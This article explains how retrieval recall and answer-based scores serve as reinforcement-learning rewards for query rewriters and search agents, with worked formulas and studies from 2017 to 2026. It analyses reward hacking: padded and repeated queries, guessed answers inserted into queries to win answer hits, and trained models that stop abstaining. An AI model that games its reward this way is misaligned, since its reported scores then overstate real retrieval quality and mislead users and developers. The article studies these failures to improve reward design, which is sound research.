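# Retrieval recall as a reinforcement-learning reward for search agents and query rewriters

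## How finding the right documents becomes a training reward

A language model can answer a question from memory, or it can write a query for a search engine and answer from the results. A poor query leaves it with nothing useful to read. Since about 2017, researchers have trained models to write better queries by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One obvious reward is retrieval recall, the share of the relevant documents that the queries found. Another depends only on the final answer. The choice matters because training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, intended or not. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the thing it was supposed to measure does not.

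A multi-hop question needs facts from more than one page. *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of which US state the materials scientist Sang-Wook Cheong works in. Cheong's Wikipedia page gives his employer, Rutgers University, and the Rutgers page places the university in New Jersey. Rutgers isn't in the question, so a person would look up Cheong first to find out what to look up next.

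The retriever, the search engine in such a system, takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. It either matches keywords, usually with the BM25 formula, or compares vectors that a neural network computes from the query and from each document, which is called dense retrieval. A query rewriter is a model that turns the user's question into one query, or one batch of queries, and then stops. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025) treats query rewriting as a reinforcement-learning problem with a single step, in which the user's question is the state, the rewritten query is the action, and a retrieval score is the reward.

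A search agent works in several steps. In the loop described by Wang, Wei and colleagues in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), the model is given the question and all its earlier queries and results. It then either issues another query, whose top results are added to the history, or gives its answer, which ends the episode. In the Cheong example, a rewriter has to rely on a query like "Sang-Wook Cheong university location", while an agent can read "Rutgers" in its results and search for that. *QREF* (2026) combines the two by placing a rewriter between an agent and its search engine and rewarding the rewriter for evidence beyond what the agent's own queries found.

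### One training step

During training, the model attempts each question from a dataset several times. Each complete attempt, including its searches, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In one, it searches for Cheong's name. In another, it searches for "materials scientists in the United States", and in a third it answers without searching.

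The system then runs the searches on a real retriever, which training leaves unchanged. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita, 2018) treats the search engine as a black box. The model submits a query and receives documents and a reward, with no access to anything in between. Reinforcement learning is used here largely because it works as long as a program can score the result, even if nobody knows how the engine ranks documents or has written an example query for each question.

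The scoring program compares each rollout with labels stored in the dataset. Finally, training updates the model's weights to make the text of better rollouts more probable and that of worse ones less probable. Wang and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages in each rollout from this update, so that the model learns only from its own reasoning, queries and answers.

A small laboratory can do this kind of training. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a 4-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions, with five rollouts per question, in 28 to 31 hours on two GPUs. Jiang and colleagues use a 3-billion-parameter model, and Wang and colleagues use models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the evidence on recall rewards comes from open models of about this size, tested on questions with short factual answers, so the results may not carry over to much larger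 models or to open-ended research.

### Scoring the documents

Document recall needs a list of gold documents for every question, that is, documents which the dataset labels as relevant. Nogueira and colleagues use it directly as the reward, counting only the top k results:

Recall@k = (gold documents among the top k results) / (all gold documents)

The Cheong question has two gold documents, so the score can be 0, 0.5 or 1. For an agent that searches several times, the natural extension is to pool the results of all its searches and compute the share of the gold documents in the pool.

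Many datasets store answers but no gold documents. The common substitute is the answer hit:

Answer hit = 1 if any reference answer appears as a string in the retrieved text, otherwise 0

A reference answer is the answer, or one of several accepted answers, stored with the question. Wang and colleagues compute the answer hit over the text from all of an agent's searches and call it a recall reward. Jiang and colleagues use a version for a single ranked list, which checks whether at least one of the top N documents contains an answer. The answer hit is cheap, but it is all or nothing. On the Cheong question it gives no credit for finding his own page, which does not mention New Jersey. It also fails on questions whose answer is yes or no, and Zhao and colleagues left HotpotQA's comparison questions out of their experiments for that reason. (HotpotQA is the dataset of two-page Wikipedia questions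 from which the Cheong example comes.)

Neither score depends on where in the list a document stands. NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, does:

DCG@k = the sum, over ranks i = 1 to k, of relevance(i) / log2(i + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering)

Relevance is 1 for a gold document and 0 for any other, unless the dataset has finer grades. If the two gold documents are at ranks 1 and 3, DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the best possible value is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and NDCG@10 is 0.92. If they are at ranks 4 and 9, NDCG@10 is 0.45. Recall@10 is 1 in both cases. NDCG needs the same gold labels as recall and suits settings where the reader looks only at the first few results. Jiang and colleagues choose the reward based on the available labels, using Recall@k for searches of medical literature, answer hits for question-answering datasets, and NDCG for the standard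 retrieval benchmarks.

### Scoring the answer

An outcome-only reward needs reference answers and nothing else. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the model's final answer equals a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation means removing differences that do not matter, such as capital letters and punctuation. Word-level F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as unordered collections of words and counts the overlap:

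precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This "recall" refers to words in an answer, not documents. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts.

If the reference is "New Jersey" and the model answers "state of New Jersey", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67. If the model answers "New York", exact match is still 0, but F1 is 0.5 because one of the two words is right. F1 therefore penalizes extra words less, but it also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. Exact match, in turn, can understate how much two answers agree. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, compares one person's answers with other people's answers to the same questions and finds 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came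 from optional extra words rather than real disagreement.

### Two errors in the labels

Document scores depend on accurate labels, and the Cheong question shows two ways labels can go wrong. HotpotQA marks the pages "Sang-Wook Cheong" and "Rutgers University" as gold, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a third page, "History of Rutgers University", also gives the state. They also mention a passage that contains the answer string but has no bearing on where Cheong works. It is about something named after a lawn ornament store in Wayne, New Jersey.

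| Pages retrieved | Document recall | Answer hit | Enough to answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sang-Wook Cheong; Rutgers University | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Sang-Wook Cheong; History of Rutgers University | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Sang-Wook Cheong only | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| The lawn ornament passage only | 0 | 1 | No |

Document recall scores a complete set of evidence at 0.5, the same as half a set, because the history page has no label and counts as a miss. Answer hit scores the complete set at 1, but it also gives a 1 to the text about lawn ornaments.

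Both errors are common enough to matter. MS MARCO is a collection of 8.8 million passages with questions from a web search engine, and each question has on average 1.1 labelled passages. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read top-ranked passages that had no label and judged 70% of them relevant. Annotators see only the top results of one retriever, so a query that finds relevant passages outside those results will probably earn no reward for them. Occasionally the gold label is wrong. In one example from *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), the labelled passage for a question about the founding of a professional ice hockey body gives the year as 1997, while an unlabelled passage gives the correct year, 1917.

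There is less evidence on false hits. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a hand check of 20 training questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, each with the answer string somewhere in the top three passages. In 30% of the cases, the passages containing the string gave no evidence for the answer. For example, one question asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the matching passage mentions Dmitri Mendeleev only in passing while discussing someone else's work. The sample is small, but these were top-ranked passages, where accidental matches should be least common.

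### From scores to an update

Most of the recent search agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a rollout's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage.

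Suppose four rollouts on the Cheong question earn document recall of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.415, so the advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. (This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Huang and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which would give advantages of 0.78, 0.78, −0.26 and −1.31.) The rollout that scored 0.5 made a good first search, which found Cheong's page, but the update makes that search slightly less likely because the rollout's recall was below average.

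If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between rewards. With rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55, the best rollout gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. So when the main scores tie, a tiny bonus or penalty affects the advantages as much as a large one would. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related problem with lopsided groups, where a lone success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each success in an even split. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

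Suppose that one of the two rollouts with full recall used two searches and the other used eight. Both get 0.90, and so does every token of the six surplus queries, so the update makes those queries more likely too. Nothing in the reward discourages them. The *DeepSeekMath* formula counteracts this slightly by dividing each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token of a long success is reinforced less than a token of a short one. But the same division also reduces the per-token penalty for a long failure, and it doesn't depend on whether a given search found anything.

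### Why more searches never hurt recall

The problem with recall as a reward is that extra searches can never lower it. A search can add documents to the retrieved pool but cannot remove any, and the total number of gold documents is fixed. The answer hit can't fall either, because the answer string stays in the retrieved text once a search has found it. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that are gold, does fall when a search adds irrelevant documents, so some rewards combine it with recall in an F-beta score.

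A pure recall reward gives the agent an incentive to keep searching. If each query finds the evidence with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit after n queries is 1 − 0.7^n. That is 0.30 after one query, 0.76 after four and 0.97 after ten. The tenth query adds only about one percentage point, but the reward does not penalize the extra query, so the best policy is to search until a turn limit or a full context window ends the episode. The independence assumption is generous, since a paraphrased query often returns the same passages, but this overlap only shrinks the gain from another search and cannot make it negative.

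The argument applies to agents and rewriters that send a batch of queries, but not to a rewriter that sends a single query under a fixed k, because there each document that enters the top k pushes another one out. Exact match does not penalize extra searches either. A correct answer scores 1 whether it took two searches or eight, although surplus text may eventually lead the model to a wrong answer, which lowers the reward.

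### Paying for the search or for the answer

Both kinds of reward are in wide use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of research agents, list seven systems whose reward consists of correct format and final-answer accuracy, and seven with more elaborate rewards. (The line is blurry: DeepRetrieval is on the first list, although its reward is a retrieval score.)

A recall reward is useful because it credits the search directly, even when the answer is wrong. Suppose all four rollouts on the Cheong question end with "New York". Exact match is 0 for each, so the advantages are all zero, and the update cannot favour the rollout that found both gold pages over the one that found neither. Huang and colleagues make this point about tied groups in general. The harder the question, the more often every rollout fails. Wang and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment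 problem, because one score at the end of a long episode gives little information about which earlier queries helped or hurt.

An outcome-only reward can also reinforce searches that contributed nothing to the answer. *Search-G1* (2026) argues that an agent that runs a pointless query and then answers correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that found the evidence. Even small models can answer some questions from memory. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model in that paper answered 14% of held-out Natural Questions correctly without searching.

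The argument for rewarding only the outcome is that the user asked for an answer, not documents. Retrieved evidence is useful only if the model uses it, and often it does not. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) reports that a key fact can appear in the search results without the agent using it in its reasoning, so rewarding the fact's presence in the results would not penalize this failure. The paper's method therefore checks for key facts only in the agent's reasoning.

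Question-answer pairs are plentiful, but gold documents are expensive to label. The labels usually come from crowdworkers, who write questions over a chain of documents and mark the supporting paragraphs. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) cites this expense as an argument against retrieval rewards. Zhao and colleagues add that the labels apply only to the collection they were made for, so evidence marked in Wikipedia is of little help for training on medical records. Rewarding any retrieved document that contains the answer avoids the expense, but it also rewards irrelevant documents that happen to include the answer text.

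Still, exact match only approximates what the user wants. It gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the method of Search-R1, an agent rewarded for exact match, and tested it on questions whose evidence had been deleted from the collection. Within 100 training steps, the share of abstentions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. Reference answers also have gaps. The paper on evidentiality-guided generation includes a hand check of 50 apparent mistakes by a question-answering model on Natural Questions, and 23 of them were faults in the annotation, such as a correct answer missing from the accepted list or a question with more than one reading.

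## The first query rewriters trained on document recall, 2017 and 2018

A search engine that matches keywords misses relevant documents whose wording differs from the query. People get around this by rewording the query, and by one estimate, 28 to 52% of web queries modify an earlier one. An old automatic remedy, pseudo-relevance feedback, runs the query once, assumes the top results are relevant, and adds words from them to the query. Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, kept this procedure but trained a small neural network to choose the words, with document recall as the reward.

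### Choosing words from the first results

The system first sends the original query to Lucene, an open-source search engine, which ranks documents with BM25. The candidates for the new query are the words of the original query plus the first 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles. That makes about 2,100 candidates, the most that fitted on one GPU. For each candidate word t and query q, the network computes a probability of selecting the word:

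P(t | q) = σ(U · tanh(W[φ(q); φ(t)] + b))

Here φ(q) is a vector for the query and φ(t) is a vector for the candidate word and the words around it. W, U and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the system selects each word at random with its computed probability, so the same query can produce different rewrites. After training, it selects every word whose probability exceeds a threshold. The selected words form the new query, and the reward is the Recall@40 of its results.

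The training algorithm, REINFORCE, minimizes this loss for each query:

loss = (R − B) × the sum, over the selected words, of −log P(t | q)

R is the recall and B is a baseline, the recall the system expects for this query. R − B plays the same role as the advantage in GRPO. Without a baseline, a rewrite with recall 0.8 would be strongly reinforced even on an easy query where most rewrites reach 0.9. Subtracting B adjusts for the difficulty of the query, which makes the updates less noisy. In GRPO the baseline is the mean reward of the group of rollouts, whereas Nogueira and Cho trained a second network to predict B from the query and the candidates.

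In early experiments the selection probabilities became so extreme that the model stopped trying new words, so a term was added to the loss to counteract this. As in basic GRPO, all the selected words get the same credit, including useless ones.

### Recall gains on three datasets

All three datasets have gold documents that nobody had to label by hand:

- TREC-CAR uses the structure of Wikipedia. A query is an article title plus a section heading, such as "Sea Turtle, Diet", and the gold documents are the paragraphs of that section.
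- Jeopardy uses questions from the television quiz. The only gold document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer.
- Microsoft Academic (MSA) uses the titles of research papers as queries. The gold documents are the papers that each one cites, 17.9 on average.

Labels of this kind take little effort to produce, and the datasets have between 118,000 and 585,000 training queries. But the labels leave out some relevant documents. A paragraph about what sea turtles eat counts as a wrong result if it appears in a different section, as does a relevant paper that the source paper doesn't cite.

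| Recall@40, in % | TREC-CAR | Jeopardy | MSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best pseudo-relevance feedback | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Best supervised word classifier | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Best rewriter trained on recall | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated upper bound | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

Nogueira and Cho report a relative gain in recall of 5 to 20% over strong baselines. Over the strongest, the supervised classifier, the gain is 6 to 8%, or 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. This comparison is the most informative because the classifier learned from the same gold documents. Its training data labeled a word as useful if adding that word alone improved retrieval by more than 0.5%, which misses words that help only in combination. The recall reward scores the whole query, so it can reward such combinations. Nogueira's doctoral thesis, *Learning Representations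 and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019), adds significance tests and marks the recall gains as significant on all three datasets.

The system could also rewrite a query repeatedly, reading new results each time, but more than one rewrite brought no significant improvement.

### Estimating how much recall was left to gain

Nogueira and Cho estimated the best recall a rewriter could reach with this search engine by dividing the test queries into small groups, of 100 for example, and training a separate model on each group until its recall stopped rising. Each model overfits by learning which words work for its own queries, using labels that a rewriter in normal use would not have. The average recall of these models is the upper bound in the table. Nogueira and Cho call this bound conservative because training may have missed better queries, so the true maximum could be higher.

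By this estimate, the rewriter achieved 35% of the possible improvement over the original query on TREC-CAR, 54% on Jeopardy and 19% on MSA. The authors concluded that there was a lot of room for improvement. They did not know what caused the gap, but suspected that good selection strategies are hard to learn and that a black-box search engine provides too little information about how it works.

However, part of the gap may be impossible to close. The overfitted models were trained on the gold documents of the same queries used to test them. They may have learned words that can't be predicted from a query and its first results, and better training wouldn't help a rewriter find those words for a new query.

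### Ten rewriters and an aggregator

The best 2017 rewriter took eight to ten days to train on one GPU. In 2018, Nogueira and colleagues cut this to one day, with the same total computation, by splitting the training queries at random into ten parts and training a separate rewriter on each. For a new query, the system searches with the original and all ten rewrites, and an aggregator merges the results. The aggregator scores each document by multiplying the sum of its 1/rank over all the result lists by a neural network's estimate of its relevance to the original query.

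Replacing the single 2017 rewriter with ten rewriters and the aggregator raised Recall@40 from 33.7% to 53.5% on Jeopardy, from 15.1% to 18.9% on MSA, and from 31.6% to 36.7% on a new TREC-CAR test set. Some of the gain comes from the aggregator, which raised the single rewriter's recall on Jeopardy to 42.0%.

### Training on recall and reporting average precision

The reward was again Recall@40. Nogueira and colleagues also tried rewarding four scores that depend on rank, and found that these led to similar or slightly worse performance. NDCG was one of them. The others were:

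- Mean average precision (MAP), the mean over all queries of the average precision defined below.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the mean of 1/rank for the first gold document.
- R-Precision, the share of gold documents among the top R results, where R is the number of gold documents for the query.

Average precision = (the sum, over the ranks k where a gold document stands, of precision in the top k) / (all gold documents)

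If a query's two gold documents rank 1st and 3rd, average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If they rank 4th and 9th, it is 0.24. Recall@40 is 1 in both cases.

The paper compares the rewards in one sentence, without giving numbers or specifying which score it used to judge performance. The choice of score matters because it would be unsurprising if training on recall produced the best recall. If it also produced the best MAP, that would be a much stronger argument for recall as a reward.

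The main results are in MAP because it is more common in information retrieval. Recall@40 counts a gold document equally at rank 1 and rank 40, and not at all at rank 41, so recall can rise without any improvement in MAP. In the 2017 experiments on TREC-CAR, one form of pseudo-relevance feedback raised recall from 43.6% to 45.1% while MAP fell from 19.6 to 19.5.

The rewriter trained on recall also achieved higher MAP than the original query on every dataset in both papers. Because MAP was not the reward, this is some evidence against reward hacking. But MAP relies on the same gold labels as recall, so it would not reveal whether the rewriter had learned to exploit errors in them. It also does not account for query length. For the full 2018 system, MAP also depends on the aggregator, which reorders the documents.

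The size of the MAP gain is also in doubt. The 2017 paper reports that the rewriter raised MAP on Jeopardy from 7.40 with the original query to 8.07. The 2018 paper reports a MAP of 15.9 for the same rewriter, with the same recall of 33.7%, and does not explain the difference. For ten rewriters with the aggregator, the 2018 paper reports a MAP of 30.5 on Jeopardy, but Nogueira reports 17.4 in his thesis. Depending on the source, adding nine rewriters and an aggregator either nearly doubled MAP from 15.9 or raised it by about a tenth.

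Recall is a sensible reward if a good re-ranker follows the search, because a re-ranker can only reorder the documents that the search found. Nogueira and colleagues tested this by replacing their aggregator with BERT, a much stronger language model for judging relevance. MAP on TREC-CAR rose from 14.3 to 36.4. But BERT reached 35.5 when it re-ranked the results of an ordinary pseudo-relevance feedback method, so the trained rewriters contributed only 0.9 points. They contributed 1.2 points on Jeopardy and 0.6 on MSA. Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita concluded in *Multi-Agent Query Reformulation*, the 2019 workshop version of the paper, that reinforcement learning "only marginally improves over the state of the art" at best.

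### Longer queries and repeated words

The formula for Recall@40 does not include query length. The best 2017 rewriter's queries averaged 47 words. Nogueira and Cho do not report the average length of the original queries, but in two of the three datasets these are just titles and headings. They also do not report whether queries grew longer during training.

Some of the 47 words were useless. The model often selected words like "the", which the paper attributes to a reward that does not penalize neutral words. A word that occurs in nearly every document hardly affects a BM25 ranking, so including it hardly changes the reward. Misleading words lower the reward because they bring irrelevant documents into the top 40 and push gold documents out.

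This version selects each word independently, so it can pick the same word several times if the retrieved articles repeat it. To avoid duplicates and slow searches, Nogueira and Cho built another version that selects one word at a time, keeps track of its earlier choices, and ends the query by selecting a stop symbol. It was the only version with a limit on query length, 50 words, but its queries averaged 15 words, so the limit was probably not the main reason they were short. Recall was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points lower than with 47 words, which suggests that most of the extra words contributed very little. Nogueira and Cho do not report how many duplicates either version produced. For the ten rewriters of 2018, Nogueira and colleagues report no query lengths and no limit.

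Better measurements exist for a related rewriter with a different reward. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, studied a model that rewrites questions for a question-answering system and earns the word-level F1 of the system's answer. They compared about 12,000 quiz questions, stripped of common words, with the rewrites before and after reinforcement learning:

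| | Words per query | Average uses of each word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | 9.6 | 1.03 |
| Rewrites before reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| Rewrites after reinforcement learning | 11.9 | 1.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the rewrites were mostly well-formed questions. Afterwards, 99.8% of them began with "What is name", and a question about the author of *War and Peace* became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Buck and colleagues argue that repeating an informative word gives it more weight, as traditional search techniques do, and the rewrites got slightly better answers than the original questions. The reward here was for the answer, not for recall, so other rewards can also produce longer and more repetitive queries.

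Repetition can also come from the model rather than the reward. *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval* (2020) reports that a sequence-to-sequence model tended to generate repeated words in initial experiments. Buck and colleagues studied the same type of network.

### From selecting words to writing queries

Nogueira and Cho limited their rewriter to words from the original query and the retrieved articles because they expected learning to choose from a whole vocabulary to be too slow. Given the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the model trained on TREC-CAR selected general words such as "serves" and "accreditation", while the one trained on Jeopardy selected names such as "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug". On Jeopardy the gold document is the article named after the answer, so adding names that might be the answer is a good way to find it. The word restriction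 limited how far the model could exploit the reward this way, because it could only add names that appeared in the articles from the first search.

By 2025, rewriters such as DeepRetrieval were language models that could write any query, using facts learned in training. This allows larger gains but also more ways to exploit the reward. On the question about Sang-Wook Cheong, a model that has learned where he works can search for "Rutgers University location" even if the original query would have retrieved nothing about him. It can also add an unverified answer, "New Jersey", to the query, which makes false answer hits more likely.

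## DeepRetrieval: long queries and guessed answers

DeepRetrieval, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as its query rewriter. The paper's subtitle begins "Hacking Real Search Engines and Retrievers", where "hacking" means finding queries that suit the way a search engine ranks documents, even if a human expert wouldn't write them. It doesn't mean reward hacking. In training, without a reasoning step, the model wrote longer and longer queries, and on question-answering datasets it often put a guessed answer into the query. Both behaviors are relevant to reward hacking.

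### From a medical question to a reward

The largest gains came from searching medical literature for systematic reviews, which are meant to cover every study on a question. The model receives the question in four parts: patients, intervention, comparison and outcome. In one example, the question is how well rectal analgesia relieves pain in women with perineal trauma after childbirth, compared with other methods. The gold documents are the studies linked to a published review of the question, three in this case.

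The model first writes out its reasoning and then a query that joins search terms with AND and OR. The system sends the query to PubMed, a database of medical publications, and a program scores the results:

reward = retrieval reward + format reward

The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning and query in the required places. The retrieval reward is a stepped version of Recall@3000 for literature search, while for question-answering datasets it depends on the rank of the first passage that contains a reference answer.

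| Retrieval reward | Literature search: Recall@3000 | Question answering: rank of the first passage with an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 | 0.7 or more | 1 to 5 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 to 20 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | – |
| 2.0 | – | 21 to 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 51 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,001 to 3,000 |
| −3.5 | below 0.05 | none in the top 3,000 |

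With three gold publications, a query loses 3.5 points if it finds none of them and earns 1, 4 or 5 points if it finds one, two or three. Finding the first publication therefore adds 4.5 points, while finding the third adds only 1. With a longer list of gold documents, the reward stops rising at 70% recall, so a query that finds 14 of 20 studies scores the same as one that finds all 20, although a systematic reviewer would want the other six.

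The rewards for the remaining tasks do not rise in steps. On standard retrieval benchmarks, the reward is NDCG. Jiang and colleagues calculated it over the top 3,000 results during training and the top 10 in testing, because most queries early in training would score zero on a short list. They also trained models to write SQL queries, with a reward for returning the right data. On BIRD, the harder of two SQL datasets, they added 0.3 to the reward for any query that ran without errors.

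The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Where GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward, much as Nogueira and Cho did. PPO limits how far a single update can move the probability of a query. The objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

objective = reward − β × log(P(query) under the trained model / P(query) under the original model)

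The log term, averaged over queries, is the KL divergence between the two models, so this is called a KL penalty. It is meant to keep training stable. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.001. If training makes a query a million times more probable, the log is 13.8 and the penalty is 0.014 points, while moving up one step in the table adds at least 0.4 points to the reward. The penalty will therefore hardly discourage strange or padded queries that retrieve well.

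### Recall within the first 3,000 results

Jiang and colleagues tested the rewriter on 4,217 questions for PubMed and 1,692 for ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of clinical trials.

| Recall@3000, in % | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original description as the query | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.59 | 6.09 |
| GPT-4o | 17.59 | 16.25 |
| LEADS | 24.68 | 32.11 |
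| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.07 | 63.18 |

LEADS, the best earlier system, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained by supervised learning to imitate reference queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. DeepRetrieval has less than half as many parameters but found about 2.6 times as many of the gold publications and twice as many of the gold trials. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reference queries. A model trained by imitation learns to write like its examples whether or not they retrieve anything, and GPT-4o's queries found under 18% of the gold documents. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what each query retrieves from the real search engine, so the model can learn to write better queries than any it has been shown.

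A query can have a high Recall@3000 even when most of its results are irrelevant. Suppose the query on perineal trauma returns 3,000 publications, including all three gold ones. Recall is 100%, but the other 2,997 are irrelevant according to the labels, and checking every abstract at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours. A query that returned only 50 publications, including the same three, would get the same score, and recall is the only measure Jiang and colleagues report for this task. The measure suits teams that write systematic reviews reasonably well, since they do screen thousands of abstracts because a missed study can change a conclusion. It is less informative for a doctor with ten minutes, or for an agent that has to fit the results into its context window.

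The limit of 3,000 does penalize the broadest queries. One test question, about the drug desmopressin and blood transfusion during surgery, has 27 gold publications. A query that joined all four parts of the description with OR found none of them, presumably because it matched so many records that the gold ones fell outside the first 3,000. GPT-4o joined three terms with AND and found 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the synonyms "surgery" and "DDAVP" and found 20.

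DeepRetrieval's query for this question requires the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial", which isn't in the description. The gold lists come from systematic reviews, which often include only randomized trials, so the phrase probably helps by matching how the labels were made. That is useful to someone writing the same kind of review, but anyone who also wanted observational studies would miss them without being told.

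### Queries that kept growing

In the runs without reasoning, the model wrote the query directly. Jiang and colleagues tracked query length on PubMed and found that it rose during training. At step 400, the most common rewarded queries were wordy. By step 600 they had become repetitive, and one contained "ovarian atrophy" many times. Training and testing ran more than eight times slower than with reasoning because the model took so long to write its output. A test at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours instead of one, and the researchers stopped the run early.

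Repeating a term in a Boolean OR query doesn't change the results, so "ovarian atrophy OR ovarian atrophy" matches the same records as "ovarian atrophy". Like the useless "the" in the 2017 queries, the repetition left recall unchanged and so didn't lower the model's reward. It used hours of the researchers' computing time, but the reward didn't account for that. The only firm limit was 500 tokens for the whole response.

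Jiang and colleagues describe the long queries as a local minimum. Early in training, some wordy queries happened to earn a reward, so the update made wordiness more likely, and the model kept expanding its queries instead of learning better ones. They argue that the reasoning step prevents this by making the model consider several readings of a question before it writes a query. Recall without reasoning was lower throughout training, which fits this account. But the evidence comes from one tracked run, and stopping early may explain part of the gap in the final PubMed score.

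Reasoning also mattered much less on other tasks. Without it, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Natural Questions, but only from 72.9% to 72.5% on SQuAD. On Spider, the easier SQL dataset, removing the reasoning step raised the general-purpose 3-billion-parameter model's score from 68.79% to 70.24%. In the literature-search runs with reasoning, the reasoning got shorter from about training step 50. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped the model explore at first but helped little once the model had found a good strategy.

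Query length seems to depend more on the model than on the reward. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way, wrote much shorter queries than Qwen did with reasoning, and the two reached similar recall between steps 1,400 and 1,800.

The growth in query length is closer to waste that the reward didn't discourage than to reward hacking. Recall on PubMed rose from 9.46% before training to 51.90% after training without a reasoning step, so the long queries did find far more of the right documents, and the model would have earned more reward with shorter, better ones. Agents that return a set of documents can pad that set in a similar way, and their padding is more likely to raise their score.

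Repeating a word in the query can help with BM25, unlike with Boolean search, because BM25 adds the word's contribution to the score each time it occurs in the query. The claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed", from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, retrieved pages about unemployment and missed the page on Ron Dennis, the former head of the McLaren racing team. DeepRetrieval's rewrite begins "((Ron Dennis IS-A person AND Ron Dennis IS-A employed)" and continues with the same pattern for "unemployed", so it contains the name four times and each of the job words once. With this query, the right page came first, and NDCG@10 rose from 0 to 1.

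### Writing the answer into the query

For question-answering datasets, the reward depends on retrieving a passage that contains the answer string, and the surest way to do that is to search for the string itself. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection. An invented example shows how it can raise the reward. The question is where the painter Ada Lindqvist was born, and the reference answer is Uppsala. The query "Ada Lindqvist painter born" earns 2 points because the first passage containing "Uppsala" appears at rank 40.

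If the model guesses Uppsala and adds it to the query, BM25 favors passages with both names. A passage about Lindqvist's childhood in Uppsala moves up to rank 3, and the reward is 5. The guess is right, and the search finds the evidence for it. But the reward would also be 5 if the passage at rank 3 mentioned only that a museum in Uppsala owns two of her paintings.

If the model guesses Gothenburg, the top results are about her exhibitions in Gothenburg, and the first passage with "Uppsala" drops to rank 400. The reward is 0.5, so training discourages the guess on this question. When a user asks a similar question after training, no reward is computed to correct a wrong guess. In this example, the top results all connect Lindqvist with Gothenburg, so a model that reads them could easily give Gothenburg as her birthplace.

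With these numbers, guessing raises the expected reward when the chance of being right, p, is above 1/3, because 5p + 0.5(1 − p) then exceeds 2. A model that guesses wrong 60% of the time would still average 2.3 points. The threshold rises to about 65% if a wrong guess pushes the answer out of the top 3,000, but that will seldom happen if the query keeps the painter's name.

To measure how often this happened, Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each query for text that matched a reference answer and could not have come from the question, and to write a version of the query without that text. They then ran both versions and compared the results.

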